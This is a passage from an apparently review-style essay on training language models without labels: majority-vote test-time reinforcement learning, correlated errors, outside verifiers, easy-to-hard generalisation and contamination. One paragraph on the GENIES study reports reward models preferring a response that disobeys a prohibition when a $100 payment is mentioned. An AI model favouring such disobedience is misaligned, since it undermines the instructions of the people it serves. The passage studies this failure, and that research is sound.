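(The estimate can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.) A fifth of the rewards can be wrong without changing the direction of training if the errors are unrelated to one another, but the same number of errors does severe damage if they follow a common rule.

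The explanation also accounts for some majority votes that training corrected. The original model's majority vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After training on votes for other questions, the majority vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have changed.

This does not make the two kinds of training equivalent in the long run. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive updates were slightly related and accumulated a little faster than they would by chance. Doubling the number of questions per update also did not clearly close the gap with training on true answers.

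This result is especially worrying under distribution shift, because a new setting often causes the same mistake repeatedly. The band-gap models in GeSS gave values that were too low on average because the method of calculation had changed, and a language model might misread every dose at a hospital that writes its units differently. Majority votes would reinforce such an error across all the questions. Most of this research uses competition mathematics, which is a poor test of that case.

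### Other model families

Qwen models dominate the literature, and they may be unusually easy to improve. Wilson and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that Qwen models improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness. If such rewards help, a gain from training on majority votes isn't by itself evidence that the votes contained useful information.

Zuo and colleagues therefore tested other families as well. These are accuracies in percent before and after TTRL:

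| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

Models other than Qwen also improve, but mostly by less. The AIME results call for some caution because the exam has only 30 questions, so 27 points is about eight questions. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the scores of the six models in the main experiments changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points. Wrong answers may be less spread out when a vote has only four options, though the models may also have known too little of the science.

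Wilson and colleagues found that the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the true-answer update, within the margin of error, for three Qwen models and two Llama models. The update from a confidence reward was less consistent. Its cosine with the true-answer update was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models and between 0.76 and 0.79 on the Llama models. Their full training runs used only a Qwen model, so it isn't known whether similar updates lead to similar results in Llama.

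### Help from outside the model

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The vote may differ from the model's most probable answer, which more samples can fix, or that answer may itself be wrong, which generally can't be detected without outside information. The earlier two-worlds argument applies here too, with answers in place of stains.

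Many proposed improvements address only the sampling problem. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives less weight to questions on which the responses disagree, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict criteria and otherwise uses the votes to rule answers out. Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller changes to the model after a close vote. It matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But if 95% of responses share a wrong answer, all these methods will treat that answer as highly reliable.

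*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), which studies which questions to label, includes an experiment that used true answers to remove every question with a wrong vote from training. This greatly reduced collapse, which identifies wrong votes as the cause, but it is not a practical remedy because it requires a true answer for every question. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training on votes as a race between the leading answers and proposes a way to predict beforehand which questions are still open. A developer might save labels by leaving out questions whose outcome is settled, but some of those will have settled on the wrong answer.

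For some tasks, a program can easily check an answer by testing a proposed integral at a few points, running code against test cases, or verifying a formal proof. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check responses before counting their votes, to keep a common mistake from gaining votes from round to round. He et al. report preliminary evidence that rewards from checking can avoid collapse. They also describe methods that reward a model for correctly predicting the next words of unlabelled text, which is continued pre-training in the form of reinforcement learning. In both cases, the information comes from outside the model. A question with a reliable checker is closer to a labelled question than to an unlabelled one, even if nobody has written down the answer.

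Unlabelled questions can also help a developer decide whether a model needs adapting. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) recorded a model's confidence on many data sets and trained a small second model to predict its accuracy from the pattern of confidence. On new data sets, the predictions were on average about as good as testing the model on 40 labelled examples. That is a modest standard, since a test on 40 examples has a standard error of about 7 points if the true accuracy is 70%. Training the predictor also requires labelled results from many other data sets, and no method that Fu and colleagues tried was reliable in every setting.

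### Easy labels for hard questions

A developer who can't label the target may be able to label something easier. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, defining difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, number of reasoning steps, and question length. The data sets covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and arithmetic word problems.

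They measured success with a version of the recovered share:

$$\frac{A_{\text{easy}}-A_{\text{untrained}}}{A_{\text{hard}}-A_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

All three accuracies are for hard test questions. The subscripts show whether the model had labelled easy examples, labelled hard examples or neither. Unlike the recovered shares for adaptation methods, this share is for a model with no target data, since the easy questions are the source.

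Llama-2-70b usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The share stayed near 100% for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters that were trained on high-school questions and tested on college ones. It fell when the training and test questions differed more in difficulty. With labelled 8th-grade science questions in the prompt, models recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, compared with 57% for 3rd-grade questions.

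Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. They found that spending a fixed budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard labels. Easy labels also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

The hard-trained reference, however, used only eight or ten labelled examples in a prompt, or 160 for the methods that trained parameters. A share of 100% therefore means that a few easy examples were as useful as the same number of hard ones, not that they could replace thousands of hard examples. Hase and colleagues believe that the examples taught the models almost nothing new and instead drew out knowledge the models already had. On that view, an easy question can be enough because it only has to show what kind of answer is wanted.

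### Reward models and unfamiliar instructions

Examples meant to show a model what is wanted can fail to do so if they fit several descriptions. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* using reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They built 69 pairs of source and target data. Some pairs simply cover very different subjects, such as programming and American history, while others test for a particular misunderstanding.

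They compare each model with the same model trained on the target task, using up to 650 labelled examples and whichever of seven training methods works best. They divide target accuracy after source training by target accuracy after target training and call the ratio elicitation. LLaMA-30B, trained to judge answers to programming tasks, reached 84% accuracy on history questions, an elicitation of 87%. Random guessing gets half of these comparisons right, so an elicitation of about 50% means nothing carried over. Elicitation therefore looks more impressive than a recovered share, which would be about zero in that case.

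Results on the targeted tests were much less encouraging. In one test, an instruction forbids something but includes the detail that the responder would receive $100 for doing it. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. Clymer and colleagues found that the trained models tended to favour whichever response was more probable as ordinary text. LLaMA-30B preferred the more probable response on 70% of target examples and the correct response on only 66%.

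As in Waterbirds, the source labels fit two rules almost equally well, "follows the instruction" and "sounds like the internet", because the better response usually also reads more naturally. Larger models did better on the pairs that were merely far apart, but on average they did no better on the targeted pairs.

Clymer and colleagues collected 15 difficult source-target pairs into a benchmark. Training on the target would have raised elicitation by 48 points over the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the source raised it by 4 points, and the best method raised it by 12, a quarter of the gain from training on the target. That method finds a single direction in the model's internal activations that separates good responses from bad ones. When trained on the target itself, it was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning (86% against 94%), so its advantage came from generalising better,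 not from fitting labels better. Its accuracy was at or below chance on six of the 15 pairs.

A quarter is far below the 70% to 100% that Hase and colleagues found, but the results don't conflict, because Clymer and colleagues chose pairs on which fine-tuning was known to fail, while Hase and colleagues changed only the difficulty of the task. Neither study trained on unlabelled target inputs. The rules of GENIES don't allow this, because real inputs wouldn't divide into good and bad responses as neatly as its examples do.

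Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and the hardest targets can differ from one model to another. In the sentence-pair experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, OPT-30B scored 76.8% on science sentences and 49.7% on near-paraphrases, while OLMo2-32B scored 60.7% and 69.6%.

### Unknown pre-training data

Hase and colleagues couldn't establish whether their test questions were in the models' pre-training data. If Llama-2 had memorised the answers to some college questions, a few easy examples could have been enough to make it output them. Hard examples would have had the same effect, so easy examples would have achieved close to 100% of the gain from hard ones without any generalisation from easy to hard. That percentage could be quite different on questions the model had never seen.

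Contamination is also a problem for label-free reinforcement learning. If a model partly remembers an answer, that answer may appear in only 40% of its responses but still win a majority vote because the errors are scattered. Training would then make the model give the remembered answer confidently. The AIME 2024 questions were public for months before Qwen2.5-Math was released. Wang and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues both cite research on contamination as a possible source of the gains.

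The gains could still be useful even if the test questions overlapped with the pre-training data. A hospital, for example, could benefit from a method that draws out answers to its questions that are scattered across the web. But the gains would be a poor guide to performance on questions that nobody has answered yet. Hase and colleagues recommend testing on questions that are private or newer than the model's training data, which rules out memorised answers but not earlier training on similar problems.
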